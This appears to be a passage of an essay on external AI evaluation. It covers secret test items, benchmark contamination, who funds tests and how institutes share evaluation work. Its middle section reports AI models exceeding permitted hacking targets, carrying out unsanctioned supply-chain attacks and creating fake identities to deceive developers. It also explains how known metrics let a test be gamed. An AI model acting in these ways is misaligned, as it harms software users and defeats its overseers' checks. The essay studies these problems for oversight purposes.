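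Other figures in the announcement changed after OpenAI published it. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI told her that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. This is plausible, but a company that can choose which run to report can pick the most flattering one. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what changed in a test whenever they revise its score.

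### Tests the developer knows about

OpenAI also announced results from a new safety test, which it designed with the Hugging Face incident in mind. It gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute then built its own simulation and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Transformer reports that Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers. So Astra looked more dangerous than earlier models in a context that an outsider chose, although it had looked much safer than its predecessor in its developer's own test.

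Both results may be correct, because the tasks differed. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, suspects that OpenAI fixed specific problems without removing the tendencies behind them. In a broader test, which simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This improvement is worthwhile but much smaller than a fall from 48% to zero, which fits Greenblatt's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

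*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators often have good reason to hide both their test items and their metrics from the developer. It compares AI developers with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and changed how they ran. An AI developer wouldn't need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system. Knowing the metric can be enough to game a test. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse every refund would pass a test that counted only false promises.

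Early results from the first ARC-AGI test suggest how much familiarity with the puzzles can matter. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, a program that had won a competition in 2020 solved 39% of the public puzzles but 17% of an unpublished set. The score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14%, while Greenblatt's approach scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the unpublished ones. The public puzzles were also easier, so familiarity can't fully explain the two drops.

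Evaluators have difficulty keeping their probes secret, because testing a model that runs on the developer's computers requires sending the probes there. ARC Prize therefore calls its unpublished games "semi-private". It requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify whether a developer keeps such an agreement. A developer may also know a test's format without having seen the questions, and NAAIMES warns that training on the format can raise a score too.

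Who funds a secret test also matters. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from unpublished problems so that models couldn't have been trained on them. OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25%, when models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. But OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and Fortune (2025) reports that it apparently told Epoch AI to keep this quiet until the day it unveiled o3. The funding doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but people who took "unpublished" as a guarantee lacked a fact they needed to judge it.

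### The price of secrecy

Secret probes are harder for anyone but the evaluator to check. An evaluator could write unfair probes or score them carelessly, and readers would see only a percentage.

ARC Prize tries to make up for this. It publishes its testing code and a set of games, and three outside academics review its methods. It discloses its donors, who include AI companies. Staff with an interest in a developer take no part in decisions about testing that developer's models. But the academics don't review every result, and somebody still has to check that ARC Prize follows its own rules. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, yet the cheapest of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. Neither the policy nor the account of Astra's results explains the exception. The exception may be harmless, but a run's budget can change its score.

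Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy makes scrutiny harder, and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose tests the public can't see. A neutral intermediary could also watch the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control to such a body, which would itself need to be trustworthy. More simply, evaluators could publish each set of probes once they have replaced it, so that outsiders could at least check old results.

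Developers have a different complaint, that secrecy stops them from helping. After METR audited one of Anthropic's early models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can tell the evaluator more about the model without learning more about the test. The evaluator may waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think the evaluator's independence may be worth the lost time.

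### Writing tasks and deciding what counts

An outsider can supply contexts and still have little say over the result. NAAIMES has published three joint tests by its members, from 2024 and 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in them. In the test of ten languages, the members discussed the categories of harm together. But Singapore's institute wrote the guide for labelling the models' replies, built the tool that calculated the results and ran all the tests. Kenya's institute labelled the Swahili replies and wrote the analysis for that language.

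Kenya did more in the next exercise, which tested AI agents. It was one of only two members besides the leaders that wrote new tasks, and its tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation covered risks from its own region. This gave Kenya some say in the design, but the leaders' rules and tools still determined the scores, and the reports contain no sign that Kenya ran any models.

Scoring rules determine whether a context reveals a fault. In the language test, models sometimes gave part of a harmful instruction in Kiswahili along with a disclaimer. Someone has to decide whether this counts as a failure, and the Kenyan staff who read the replies worked within categories that others had defined. In the test of agents, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to catch the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the judges.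 India has no institute in the network, so no national institute represented Telugu or Hindi.

Wealth doesn't fully explain this division of work. Canada also translated and labelled material without any documented role in running models, while Australia ran its own tests in two of the exercises. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Evaluators also need common scoring rules to compare failure rates between languages. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. At a minimum, the institutes that know a language could test the scoring rules in that language before the leaders settle them.

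### Three ways to divide the work

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that no single kind of organisation should develop every test. The right developer depends on factors such as how much expertise and access a test needs, how sensitive its information is, and how urgent the result is. Their criteria help compare three ways to choose contexts.

The developer could propose a list and let an outsider add to it. This takes little effort and uses what the developer knows about its training data. For example, a developer that trained a model on poisonous fish recipes would have known to ask about fishing trips. But the outsider may spend most of her time on the developer's list. She should keep her additions secret until the developer can no longer change the model, and report the results for them separately. If the model does much worse on her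 contexts, the developer's list may have been too easy, or she may have looked for unusually hard cases, so readers need to see both lists.

If an outside evaluator chooses the contexts alone, the developer can't steer her with a list. But she may not know where to look, and she may have her own reasons to prefer alarming contexts. In the example of the five kinds of customer, the highest failure rate would average about 13.5%. An evaluator who published only that rate would mislead readers as much as a developer who published only the 6.5%, so she too should have to report every context she tried.

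A public body could instead set a minimum list of contexts for all developers. No developer could then drop an inconvenient context, and buyers could compare coverage between products. Thurnherr and colleagues note that public institutes can also work with classified information, which matters for tests about weapons, although they find this approach expensive. The main weakness of a minimum list is that developers can train for it, and some will do no more than the minimum. The public body could reduce this problem by naming only kinds of context, such as customers who claim that a staff member has already agreed, and having an independent evaluator write the conversations in secret.

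These arrangements can work together. For the shop's chatbot, a public list might require tests with angry customers, in long conversations and in every language the shop supports. The developer would add contexts that its training data make risky, and the outside evaluator would write the probes and add contexts of her own. If they disagree about a setting, as OpenAI and ARC Prize did about the harness, they can publish results for both versions, as long as each comparison between models uses the same version for all of them.

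The shop owner should also contribute, since she knows her customers better than the other contributors do. Like Kenya's institute, she should do more than supply material. She should help decide whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as a promise, because she will have to deal with any customer who took it as one.
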